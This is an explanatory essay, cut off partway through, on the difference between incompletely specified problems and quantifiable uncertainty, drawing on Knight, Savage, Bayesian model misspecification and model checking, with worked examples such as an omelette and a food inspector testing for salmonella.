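# Incomplete problem specification, quantifiable uncertainty and the need for explanation

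## How does an uncertain problem differ from an incompletely specified one?

A problem is incompletely specified when its statement leaves out something that matters to the answer, such as a possible cause, a condition of use or part of the goal. A problem involves quantifiable uncertainty when the person facing it knows the possibilities and can attach probabilities or error bounds to them, but does not know which one holds. Economists and decision theorists have drawn versions of this distinction since the 1920s. Machine learning researchers took it up in the 2010s to say which computer systems ought to explain their outputs.

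Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) illustrate the difference with a missile and a car in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A system that tracks a missile estimates its position from several sensors, and engineers can calculate how uncertain the estimate is. For example, if two radars make independent errors with standard deviations of 30 and 40 metres, the best weighted average of their readings has a standard deviation of 24 metres, because 1/30² + 1/40² = 1/24². By contrast, nobody can list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail, so engineers can't calculate what share of those situations their tests have covered.

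A problem is closed when people treat its specification as complete, so that every remaining unknown concerns an item already in it. Whether a problem is closed depends on how someone has stated it, as with both the car and the missile. In the missile example, the figure of 24 metres assumes that both radars are following the same object. If one has locked on to a decoy and the engineers never allowed for decoys, the calculation still gives 24 metres, even though the missile may be a kilometre away.

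Doshi-Velez and Kim drew this distinction to identify when a system needs explanation. They argued that ad servers, machines that sort mail by postcode and aircraft collision avoidance systems don't need it, either because their mistakes do little harm or because long use has validated them. In their view, the need arises when a gap in the formal statement of the problem hinders optimising or evaluating the system, and explanation is one of several ways to make such gaps visible.

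### The parts of a specification

A specification has four parts: the possible states of the world (or hypotheses about it), the available options, the evidence that counts, and the goal. Formal definitions of a decision problem have much the same parts. For example, *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) defines a decision problem by a set of outcomes, a set of alternatives, and a function that gives the value of each alternative under each outcome. It then adds probabilities that depend on what the decision-maker already knows.

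In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the statistician Leonard Savage describes someone who has offered to finish making an omelette and finds five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. The sixth egg may be rotten.

| Option | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
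| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

Any part of this problem can be incomplete. The cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette of six, in which case two states are too few. The options leave out breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelette is spoiled. The evidence may be incomplete too, since a cook who has never heard that stale eggs float will not think to test the egg in a glass of water. The goal covers eggs and washing-up but omits time, which may matter more than either if a child has to leave for school in five minutes.

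Savage himself discussed the gaps in states and options and was not much troubled by them. He wrote that if the cook is unsure about the rotten egg's effect, one admits four states instead of two. He thought this kind of repair worked in general, but it works only when someone has noticed the gap.

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave five cases in which they saw incompleteness:

- In scientific work the goal is knowledge, and nobody has a complete statement of what knowledge is.
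- In safety, a complex system has too many combinations of input and output for anyone to go through, and testers may fail to flag some of the bad outputs.
- In ethics, an idea such as fairness may be too abstract to encode in full, and a system may pick up a bias that nobody thought to guard against.
- In cases of mismatched objectives, a system pursues a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical program controls cholesterol without regard to whether patients will keep to the treatment.
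- In trade-offs, two well-defined aims such as privacy and accurate prediction compete, and nobody knows exactly how much of one has to go to gain some of the other.

Trade-offs fit this distinction least well. Experiments can measure, with error bars, how far accuracy falls as privacy protection tightens, so that part is quantifiable uncertainty. But the goal is still incompletely specified, because these measurements do not establish how much privacy a given gain in accuracy is worth.

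### Variance and bias

Doshi-Velez and Kim also put the difference in statistical terms. Uncertainty results in "quantified variance", as when a system learns from few examples or through limited sensors. Incompleteness produces "some kind of unquantified bias".

Variance measures how far repeated estimates scatter around their average, and bias is the difference between that average and the true value. If a person weighs 70 kilograms, a bathroom scale that shows 69, 70 and 71 has variance but no bias, while one that shows 72 every time has a bias of 2 kilograms and no variance. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias.

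In this ordinary sense, bias is often easy to measure. Anyone with a 10-kilogram weight can find that the scale reads 2 kilograms heavy, and subtract. Statisticians even introduce bias on purpose. In *Uncertainties*, a blog post about data science, Najmi and Sundararajan imagine a website for videos of cute animals whose staff want to know the chance that a viewer will click "Like". If three people have watched a video and all three liked it, the raw rate is 100 per cent, which is a poor estimate of the true rate. A common correction adds one imaginary viewer who liked the video and one who did not, which gives four out of five, or 80 per cent. This correction pulls every estimate towards one half, and the resulting bias can be calculated. With n viewers and a true rate p, it is (1 − 2p)/(n + 2). For three viewers and a true rate of 90 per cent, the estimate is 16 percentage points too low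 on average. The bias approaches zero as the number of viewers grows.

Najmi and Sundararajan therefore class both bias and variance as statistical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a defined quantity. They use a separate term, representational uncertainty, for the gap between that quantity and the idea it stands for. The staff of the imaginary video site want good videos, and the like rate is only a sign of quality. Videos of newborn pandas have very high like rates because hardly anyone except panda enthusiasts watches them. With a million more viewers of the same kind, the staff would know the like rate to several decimal places but would know no more about whether the videos are good. They can narrow the gap by having trained raters judge a sample of videos, but they then have to assume that the question the raters answer matches what the staff mean by "quality".

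So the contrast between variance and bias is only approximate, and the important word in Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase is "unquantified". Their example is the effect of building expert knowledge into the choice of a model. That choice may push every result in some direction, and nobody can tell how far without something outside the model to compare with. Variance can go unquantified in a similar way. A standard error calculated from ten colleagues in one office may be correct, but for a different population from the one the study was meant to cover.

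### Knight, Savage and the clairvoyant

The best-known older version of this distinction comes from economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted judgements of probability by what supports them. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die can be calculated without throwing it. The chance that a building will burn can be estimated from records of many similar buildings. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because his case is so nearly unique that nobody could collect enough others like it. He still makes an estimate, and probably a second estimate of how far to trust the first. Knight proposed calling measurable uncertainty "risk" and keeping the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

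This mattered to Knight because firms can pool the risks they can measure. An insurer that covers enough houses can predict its yearly cost from fires. In his theory, predictable costs leave no room for profit, which comes from uncertainty that nobody can measure. But he called the divergence between his statistical probabilities and his estimates a matter of degree. Someone could count how many factory extensions have paid off, or how often this particular manufacturer has judged well, and either count might be useful.

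His distinction depends on whether comparable cases exist, not on whether the specification is complete. The manufacturer may have a complete list of possibilities (demand rises, holds or falls) and still have no basis for a probability. An insurer may have a century of fire records but no entry for a new kind of cladding.

Savage dealt with the manufacturer's difficulty by redefining probability. In his theory, first published in 1954, a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if he had a subjective probability for every event and chose the act with the highest expected utility. Svetlova and van Elst (2012) point out in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, a review of the economic literature, that this sets Knight's distinction aside. A person's choices yield a probability however thin the evidence, but the theory needs an exhaustive list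 of states.

Savage recognised that this was a lot to ask and used two proverbs to explain why. To "look before you leap", a person would have to foresee every state of the world and settle on a plan for all of them. At the limit, they would choose a policy for their whole life in a single decision, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous" because it is far beyond human power. People cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. They therefore cross some bridges when they come to them, and look before they leap only within a "small world", a problem simple enough to plan in full. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience.

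Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes these remarks to mean that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds, and contrasts him with modern Bayesians who apply it everywhere. Binmore seems right about how Savage wanted people to use the theory. But Savage defined a small world as a coarser description of a larger one that still covers every possibility, whereas the usual picture is of a list with the awkward possibilities left off. For example, if one of a dozen eggs is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world that contains only that egg, and it covers 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the larger world that contains all twelve. Savage mentioned separately that people may also drop states they regard as virtually impossible.

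A small world can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still distort probabilities because it is too coarse. Savage called such a world a pseudo-microcosm. In his example, a man called Jones may win either a sedan or a convertible, and his pleasure in the convertible depends on much that the small world omits. Suppose that a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely, and that the convertible is worth 3 units more to Jones than the sedan if the summer is sunny, but only 1 unit more if it is wet. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets on the weather, with the two cars as prizes, would conclude that he gives sunshine a probability of three quarters, since (½ × 3) / (½ × 3 + ½ × 1) = ¾. Savage thought that people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he could find no practical test for one that did not take the large world "much too seriously", and he admitted that this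 was a reason for caution.

Chávez and Shachter made the idea of small and large worlds more usable. Decision analysts often imagine a clairvoyant who can answer any unambiguous question of fact. He can tell a gambler how the next coin will land, but not whether to bet on horses instead, and he never volunteers information. Learning that the next flip will give the gambler's opponent a heart attack would take a "psychic", who answers open-ended questions such as whether anything strange is about to happen. Chávez and Shachter call an uncertainty "Small World" if the clairvoyant could settle it and "Large World" if it takes the psychic.

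They also describe a planner who has to get missionaries across a river with cannibals on both banks. The plan allows for a snapped oar and a sudden storm, but the boat springs a leak and sinks, and the missionaries drown. Everyone then says that the plan was bad. The planner reasonably replies that beforehand a leak was barely more relevant than many other things that it seemed natural to leave out.

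Savage's distinction is slightly different. For him, "heads" could cover both the flip where the opponent collapses and the flip where he does not, so the gambler's list of two states was exhaustive but too coarse. A coin that rolls down a drain has landed neither heads nor tails, so the list needs a new entry. The clairvoyant can't help in either case, because no one has asked him the right question.

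Chávez and Shachter hoped that an option's behaviour under the listed uncertainties would give clues about how it would fare under unlisted ones. They measure how "brittle" an option is as beliefs change. In a simplified version of their example, a host must choose between holding a party outdoors and holding it on the porch. The outdoor party is worth 100 in sunshine and nothing in rain, while the porch party is worth 60 in any weather. With a 70 per cent chance of sun, the outdoor party has the higher expected value, at 70. To represent what the host might still learn, the chance of sun is then varied evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the outdoor party falls short of the better option at each chance of sun by 18, and the porch party by only 8, so the porch is less brittle. It may well be the better choice under many surprises too, but not if the porch collapses, a possibility the calculation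 leaves out.

### Unknown probabilities in a complete list

A problem can be completely specified even when its probabilities are unknown. In Knight's example, a man knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. Knight thought that if the man had to bet, he would have to act as though the chances were even, while someone who knew that three balls in four were red would bet quite differently. Yet the first man can still list every possibility. If the urn holds 100 balls, with at least one of each colour, there are 99 possible mixtures, and a clairvoyant could tell him which is the true one.

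Economists call this condition ambiguity. Svetlova and van Elst distinguish it from unawareness, in which the decision-maker knows only some of the possible states. Daniel Ellsberg found in 1961 that people tend to prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, which violates one of Savage's axioms. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later proposed a rule that fits this preference. A person considers a set of probabilities, works out the expected value of a bet under each, and judges the bet by the lowest. If an urn holds red and black balls and the share of red might be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, a bet paying £10 on red is worth £3 by this rule, and so is the same bet on black. If the urn is known to be half red, either bet is worth £5.

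The rule does without a single probability but keeps the list of possible outcomes, so a ball is still either red or black. Ambiguity therefore belongs with closed problems, even though Knight's followers often classify it as uncertainty. Unawareness does not belong with closed problems, and it raises the harder question of whether anyone can assign a probability to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true.

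### Why specifications stay incomplete

Often a problem is incompletely specified because the full specification would take too long to work through. Thirty yes-or-no conditions on a road (rain, low sun, a cyclist, a missing lane marking and so on) make more than a billion combinations, and testing one a second would take about 34 years. This is impractical even though everyone involved could describe how to produce the full list. Leaving things out may then be the best policy. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, models a person who tries to learn which of N states is true but whose only record of what he has seen is which of M memory states he is in. When N is small relative to M, he does almost as well as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. When N is large relative to M, it can be optimal for him to ignore some states entirely, and where signals are noisy this may hold even if all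 the states are equally likely at the start. Leung uses "small" and "big" for this ratio, so the same problem may be a small world to one person and a big world to another. The model assumes that the full set of states is available when the person chooses how to learn, but he has too little memory to keep track of them all.

In other cases, nobody has thought of the missing item. A faster computer would get through the billion combinations sooner, but it would not supply the thirty-first condition. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention gender bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text. Engineers did not intend to build in this bias, and it became apparent only afterward. Such a gap closes when someone thinks of the missing item or encounters it. Until then, the people who wrote the specification may have no reason to think it is incomplete.

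A problem may also be incompletely specified because there is no settled fact to write down. The economist David Dequech, whom Svetlova and van Elst quote, holds that the list of future events is not knowable in advance because "the future is yet to be created". G. L. S. Shackle, an economist of the generation after Knight, argued that some decisions change the conditions under which people made them, as a move in chess does. Svetlova and van Elst attribute this kind of view to Knight too, citing his phrase "inherent unknowability in the factors". But in Knight's chapter the phrase belongs to a discussion of what could make a probability real, with balls in an urn as the example, so it is weak evidence about his view of unmeasurable uncertainty. An undecided goal is a plainer example. A bank may never have decided whether fair lending means equal approval rates for different groups or equal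 treatment of applicants with equal incomes. More searching will not turn up the answer, because someone still has to choose it.

A self-driving car can present all of these obstacles: too many combinations of traffic and weather, a hazard that no engineer has imagined, and no agreement on how much delay a slightly safer manoeuvre is worth.

This kind of incompleteness is unrelated to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He also proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The axioms and rules of these systems are fully specified, whereas the omelette table is missing a row that any cook could add. An unsolved sum is not a gap in a specification either. Savage mentions a person who is unsure about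 the decimals of π but could in principle work out any of them by thinking hard enough.

### A current use of the distinction

Researchers who study how people use AI advice now draw on the same distinction. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, apply it to "trust calibration", the aim of getting people to trust a system exactly as much as it deserves. They class risk and ambiguity as small-world conditions and reserve "uncertainty" for the large world.

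Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. By the usual standard, his trust was well calibrated because the tool's answer was correct. They argue that this standard is too narrow. A decision involves choosing among options, choosing a strategy (such as following the tool, waiting for the fog to clear or asking a more experienced hiker) and, above that, forming a view of the goals and alternatives. Experiments on trust usually fix the last two in advance and measure only whether people accept the advice. Benk and Sokol say that many studies therefore turn a large-world problem into a badly formed small-world one.

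They expect the objection that the field only needs better formal definitions, and they discuss a framework that defines reliance exactly by assuming known utilities and an optimal benchmark. They answer that this framework works because someone has already settled the decision problem. They also cite Jessica Hullman and colleagues, who found that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often leave the decision problem underspecified. Hullman and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson, that studies without a utility-based framework should count as mainly descriptive.

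Benk and Sokol argue from examples and earlier literature and report no experiment of their own. They define large-world uncertainty as involving states and consequences that are neither known nor knowable. They say Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory there, although he was objecting to the demand that a person plan a whole life at once. Their hiker example supports a narrower claim than the one they make, because whether a path has trees on it is knowable. The tool was built to find the shortest route, and a designer who had thought about storms could have added shelter to the goal and tree cover to the data.

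## What happens when the right answer is missing from the list?

Philosophers of science use the example of a food inspector to show how a correct calculation on an incomplete list of hypotheses can mislead. The inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes proper care against salmonella, so she orders dishes anonymously and tests each one with a strip. She considers two hypotheses: either the kitchen is careful and each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected, or it is careless and the chance is 20 per cent. She assumes that the strips are always accurate. All five dishes she orders test positive.

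Bayes' rule describes how she should change her mind. She multiplies the probability she gave each hypothesis beforehand (its prior) by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis (its likelihood), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability that all five dishes are infected is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, in a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, in a careless one. If she began with equal priors, the probability that the kitchen is careful is now about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one in 3.2 million.

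She then wonders whether the strips were contaminated. If they were, they would read positive whatever she dipped them in, so the probability of five positives would be 1. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contamination is 1/0.00032, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen with working strips. Without any new tests, the probability of carelessness has dropped from near certainty to about 0.03 per cent.

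Few inspectors would think contaminated strips as likely as a careless kitchen, so equal priors give the new hypothesis too much weight. The table shows the result for lower priors for it, with the remaining probability split evenly between the two original hypotheses.

| Prior for contaminated strips | Contaminated strips, after five positives | Careless kitchen with working strips, after five positives |
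|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 94% |

Contamination is a more probable explanation than carelessness only if its prior probability is above about 1 in 6,250. But even in the bottom row, the chance that she is wrong to blame the kitchen's carelessness is about 190,000 times what she first calculated. If the strips are contaminated, they provide no information about the kitchen, so the chance that it is careless returns to one half. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 for contamination, the overall probability of a careless kitchen is about 57 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify closing the restaurant.

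Statisticians have disagreed about whether the first answer was a mistake. In a discussion published in 1962, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo reproduces in her blog post *G.A. Barnard*, Dennis Lindley said that such probabilities hold only among the hypotheses somebody has suggested. George Barnard objected that this makes them hard to compare. He saw no reason to treat two pennies alike because each had a one-third probability of being fair, if those probabilities came from different lists of alternatives. Lindley replied that a third is a third, and that he would bet at 2 to 1 in either case. Barnard answered that this would make sense only if Lindley knew that the condition was true. Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing that the probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer. On Lindley's reading, the inspector could correctly say "if the strips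 work, the kitchen is almost certainly careless", but she would be wrong to leave out "if the strips work".

### More data with the same list

Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* why more testing generally doesn't fix this. A statistical model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a misspecified model usually remains.

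Suppose the strips do work, but the kitchen infects 8 per cent of its dishes, a rate not on the inspector's list. She tests 100 dishes and finds 8 positive. Starting from equal priors, she favours "careless" by 78 to 1. After 500 dishes with 40 positives, she favours it by nearly 3 billion to 1. Both hypotheses are false, and the one she favours is further from the true rate in percentage points than the other.

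The measure of distance that matters here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true process gives each possible observation x a probability q(x), and a listed model gives it p(x), the divergence of the model from the truth is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)].

In words, it is the logarithm of how many times more probable an observation is under the true process than under the model, averaged over the observations that the true process produces. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. For a single dish from this kitchen, with natural logarithms:

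- Careless: 0.08 log(0.08/0.20) + 0.92 log(0.92/0.80) ≈ 0.055
- Careful: 0.08 log(0.08/0.01) + 0.92 log(0.92/0.99) ≈ 0.099

The "careful" model fits worse because it gives a positive result a probability of only one in a hundred, and positive results occur more often than that. The two divergences differ by about 0.044, so each extra dish multiplies the odds on "careless" by about 1.045 on average, a small effect that compounds as dishes are added.

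According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), belief over a finite list of hypotheses concentrates on the one with the smallest divergence from the truth, whether or not the truth is listed. This holds if every divergence is finite, a single hypothesis is closest, and each hypothesis has some prior probability. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) warn in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the closest model may still give poor values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even give the best predictions. They also warn that if two models tie, belief can swing between them for ever. For the inspector, this would happen at a true infection rate of about 6.6 per cent.

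A probability close to one, or a narrow error bar, therefore measures how well the analysis has distinguished between the listed hypotheses, but it is not evidence that the list is complete.

Error bars can also be too narrow around an estimate that is correct on average. Suppose the inspector drops her two fixed rates and estimates the infection rate directly from 1,000 dishes. Unknown to her, the kitchen cooks in batches of ten, and either every dish in a batch is infected or none is. If a fifth of the batches are infected, her estimate will centre on 20 per cent. But she treats the dishes as independent, so she reports a 95 per cent interval of about 2.5 percentage points either side, when the correct figure for 100 batches is nearly 8. Her interval will contain the true rate less than half the time. Testing ten times as many dishes would narrow both intervals, but hers would still be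 too narrow by the same factor.

### Methods that allow for a wrong model

Jewson reviews several ways of making Bayesian inference less sensitive to misspecification. A common method raises the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior. When w is below 1, the data count for less and the conclusions are more cautious. In the batch example, w = 0.1 makes each dish count as a tenth of a dish, which gives the interval the right width.

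Choosing w is difficult. Some methods do it by working out how much estimates would vary in repeated samples. This would help the inspector if she resampled whole batches, but if she resampled single dishes, she would repeat her original mistake. Jewson also notes that one learning rate can't in general correct the error bars for every parameter in a model.

Other methods change the penalty for a bad fit. The usual penalty is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the data. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few extreme observations can dominate the estimate. If nine readings of a fridge's temperature are 4°C and the tenth is mistakenly recorded as 40°C, the standard bell-curve model estimates the temperature at 7.6°C. A penalty that levels off for extreme readings keeps the estimate near 4°C. Statisticians can get a similar effect by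 using a distribution that gives extreme values more probability, although Jewson mentions cases in which one popular choice, the Student's t distribution, still gives outliers too much weight.

A decision rule can also allow for the model being wrong. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) proposes a rule in which decision-makers set a parameter for how much they fear misspecification, separate from their attitude to ambiguity. The rule is meant to keep them from underestimating, in the long run, the quantity they care about.

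These methods are mostly designed for models that are nearly right. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness to mean that small departures from the assumed model change the conclusions only slightly. Strips that always read positive are a large departure. If the inspector applied a learning rate of 0.1 to her five positives, her confidence that the kitchen is careless would fall from near certainty to 82 per cent. She would be less wrong, but contamination would still be missing from her list of possible answers.

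### Closed, complete and open problems

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced names for the ways in which a set of models, M, can stand to the truth. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define them as follows:

- A problem is **M-closed** if the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is.
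- It is **M-complete** if the true model is not on the list, but people use the listed models anyway because they are easier to compute or to explain than the model they actually believe.
- It is **M-open** if people know that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, perhaps because they lack the time or the expertise.

The inspector's problem would be M-complete if she had a detailed model of how infection depends on suppliers, fridges and cooks, and used her two fixed rates only to simplify the arithmetic. It would be M-open if she knew that real kitchens fit neither rate but did not know what to use instead.

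Few problems are literally M-closed. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection*, give the example of a computer simulation in which one of the candidate models generated the data. They add that averaging the predictions of a limited list of models often works well, so it may be reasonable to proceed as if the list were complete. But the models' probabilities then lose their ordinary meaning. A speaker at the O'Bayes (2022) statistics conference, summarising Bernardo and Smith, said that in the M-complete case, where nobody involved thinks any of the models is true, assigning probabilities to them "does not make sense".

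Yao and colleagues propose stacking, a different way of weighting models in such cases. It chooses the mixture of models that best predicts each observation after fitting the models to the others. In the kitchen that infects 8 per cent of its dishes, Bayes' rule puts all the weight on "careless" and predicts 20 per cent. Stacking gives "careless" a weight of about 37 per cent and "careful" 63 per cent, and correctly predicts 8 per cent. These weights are useful for prediction, but they are not the probabilities that the kitchen is careless or careful. A mixture of these two models can also only predict rates between 1 and 20 per cent. When the strips always read positive, stacking does no better than Bayes' rule, because both put all the weight on "careless".

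Statisticians don't fully agree on the definitions, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) acknowledges. In *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, Le and Clarke (2016) reserve "M-open" for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model, so they consider it inappropriate to assume that one exists. Kelly and colleagues use the term whenever the true process lies outside the set of models, regardless of what anyone believes.

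The inspector originally thought her list was complete, and it wasn't. Kelly and colleagues would call her problem M-open, but by the definition that Yao and colleagues use, it would become M-open only when she realised that something was missing. The difference matters because people choose their methods according to what they believe. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) warns that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed often leads to a biased prediction based on a wrong model, but someone who believes their list is complete has no reason to think the warning applies to them.

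### Checking a model against the data

The inspector has to compare the listed hypotheses with the data to find out whether all of them fit badly, because comparing them with one another can't reveal this. The statistician George Box argued for such checks in 1980, and Gelman and Shalizi made them central to their account of Bayesian statistics.

Before her visit, the inspector could have worked out how likely five positives were on her own assumptions. With equal priors, the probability is ½ × 10⁻¹⁰ + ½ × 0.00032, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 1 chance in 6,250. The chance of no positives was 64 per cent. So the evidence that made her almost certain of "careless" was also a warning that neither hypothesis was any good. This warning is lost when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

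The warning is easy to see in the methods Kelly and colleagues review for models too complicated for anyone to calculate a likelihood. In the simplest method, a computer picks a hypothesis according to the priors, simulates data from it and keeps the hypothesis if the simulated data resemble the real data. If the inspector ran 20 million simulations of five dishes, about 3,200 would give five positives, nearly all of them with "careless" as the hypothesis. She would be as confident as before if she looked only at the simulations she kept, but having to discard the other 19,996,800 is a sign of trouble.

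Gelman and Shalizi usually run the check after fitting the model, which is called a posterior predictive check. They simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look typical of the simulations. The inspector is now almost sure that the kitchen is careless, but under the fitted model the chance that another five dishes would all test positive is 0.00032, so this check also gives a warning.

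Every detailed set of results is improbable, so a low probability alone does not show that a model is wrong. Suppose the inspector tests 100 dishes from a careless kitchen and finds exactly 20 positives. The probability of that particular sequence of results is about 2 × 10⁻²², far lower than the probability of her five positives, even though the model is correct. As Mayo notes in a comment on her post, a rule that rejected hypotheses for low likelihood alone would reject them too easily. The inspector needs a test statistic, a summary of the data for which some values would indicate a poor fit. She can then calculate how often the model would produce a value at least as extreme. If the statistic is the number of positives, a careless kitchen produces 20 or more out of 100 about 54 per cent of the time, but five out of five only 0.032 per cent of the time.

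The choice of statistic determines which faults a check can detect. If the 20 positives all came from the first 20 dishes, the total would still be exactly what the model predicts, so a check based on the total would detect nothing wrong. A check based on the longest run of positives would give a result with a probability of less than one in a trillion under the model. To choose that statistic beforehand, the inspector would have to suspect that infections might come in runs. If she chose it only after seeing the results, the low probability would be weaker evidence against the model, since almost any data contain some pattern that looks unlikely in hindsight.

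Gelman and Shalizi describe a check that changed a study by Gelman and Gary King. The two were estimating how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. They began with the usual model, which assumes that redrawing shifts the bias by the same amount whatever it was before. When they graphed the data, they could see that this model was wrong, though they did not yet have another to replace it. Bias before an election predicted bias afterwards well where districts had stayed the same, but much less well where they had changed. Redrawing mainly reduced bias towards either party.

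Gelman and Shalizi take it for granted that a model is false, so they check it to learn how it fails. With enough data, any model will fail some check. If a kitchen infects 20.5 per cent of its dishes, a million tests will clearly rule out a rate of 20 per cent, but the difference is too small to matter to the inspector.

Critics have asked for more precision about when a model has failed badly enough to reject. Mayo says that anyone who claims to falsify models in this way must state the rule, and that rejecting one model does not justify accepting the next one that passes. A contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman regards his own philosophy as underdeveloped. The inspector's case supports Mayo's second point. Contaminated strips would explain five positives, but so would an infected sauce on every dish, and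 in that case the restaurant is dangerous.

### When the data fit the wrong model

A more flexible model can remove the warning and still be wrong. Suppose the inspector had treated every infection rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely beforehand. After five positives she would estimate the rate at six-sevenths, or 86 per cent. The chance that another five dishes would all test positive is then 6/11, or 55 per cent, so a check on the number of positives reveals nothing odd. The strips are still contaminated, but she now believes that the kitchen infects most of the dishes it serves. This is a drawback of Gelman and Shalizi's preference for expanding models, although they insist on checking the expanded models too.

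They borrow Mayo's idea of severity, which is that passing a test counts in a model's favour only if the test would probably have exposed an error had there been one. A check on the number of positives is fairly severe for the model with two fixed rates, which would fail if the strips were contaminated, but has almost no severity for the flexible model, which would still pass.

In some cases no check on the data can be severe. Suppose that no dish in the restaurant is infected, but the strips turn 20 per cent of clean dishes positive at random. The results will have exactly the same probabilities as those from a careless kitchen with 20 per cent of its dishes infected and perfect strips. The inspector could test a million dishes and find no sign of the error in the totals, the runs or any other statistic. The same is true if 1 per cent of dishes are infected and the strips turn about 19.2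 per cent of the clean ones positive, because the overall positive rate is again 20 per cent.

Statisticians call the infection rate here non-identified, meaning that different values fit the data equally well. Gelman and Shalizi say this is why even a model that has passed every possible check is open to criticism. One response is to put a prior on the strips' error rate, which would give the inspector a single probability for each infection rate. Gelman and Shalizi doubt this approach because the prior would supply an answer that the data cannot, and they prefer to report bounds. If a fifth of all dishes test positive, and infected dishes always do, the infection rate is between 0 and 20 per cent, and testing more dishes with the same strips will not narrow the range.

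Even these bounds hold only if the strips never miss an infected dish. To do better, the inspector needs a different kind of evidence. She could send some of the dishes to a laboratory, or dip a hundred unused strips in sterile water and see whether about 20 turn positive. Either test is simple, but she has no reason to run it until she doubts the strips.

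## Can a probability be given to possibilities nobody has thought of?

Anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding the catch-all hypothesis, "something else". If the food inspector had given it a probability of 1 per cent before her visit, her calculation would have allowed for contaminated strips even though she had never thought of them.

If a probability can be given to possibilities nobody has thought of, incompleteness is only another form of quantifiable uncertainty. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) imagines someone who receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, never having heard of short stories. This person might give each a probability of 45 per cent and leave 10 per cent for "something else". Later they hear about short stories. Philosophers call coming to consider a new possibility "awareness growth". The recipient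 can handle it by moving part of the 10 per cent to short stories.

Savage's way of deriving probabilities from choices seems to work for the catch-all too. Suppose the recipient can choose between winning £10 if the book is neither a novel nor poetry and winning £10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If they prefer the urn bet when 11 balls are red and the book bet when 9 are, their probability for "something else" is about 10 per cent. They can make this choice without any idea of what other kind of book it might be.

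Leaving out the catch-all can also seem the bolder choice. If the probabilities of "novel" and "poems" add up to one, any other kind of book has probability zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Lindley advised reserving probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

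### The probability of the evidence

Abner Shimony, who introduced the term "catch-all" in 1970, thought that nobody should give it a number. Wesley Salmon and John Earman developed the difficulty in the early 1990s. To update on evidence E, a Bayesian needs the overall probability of E. With listed hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and a catch-all C, that is

P(E) = Σ P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) + P(C) P(E | C).

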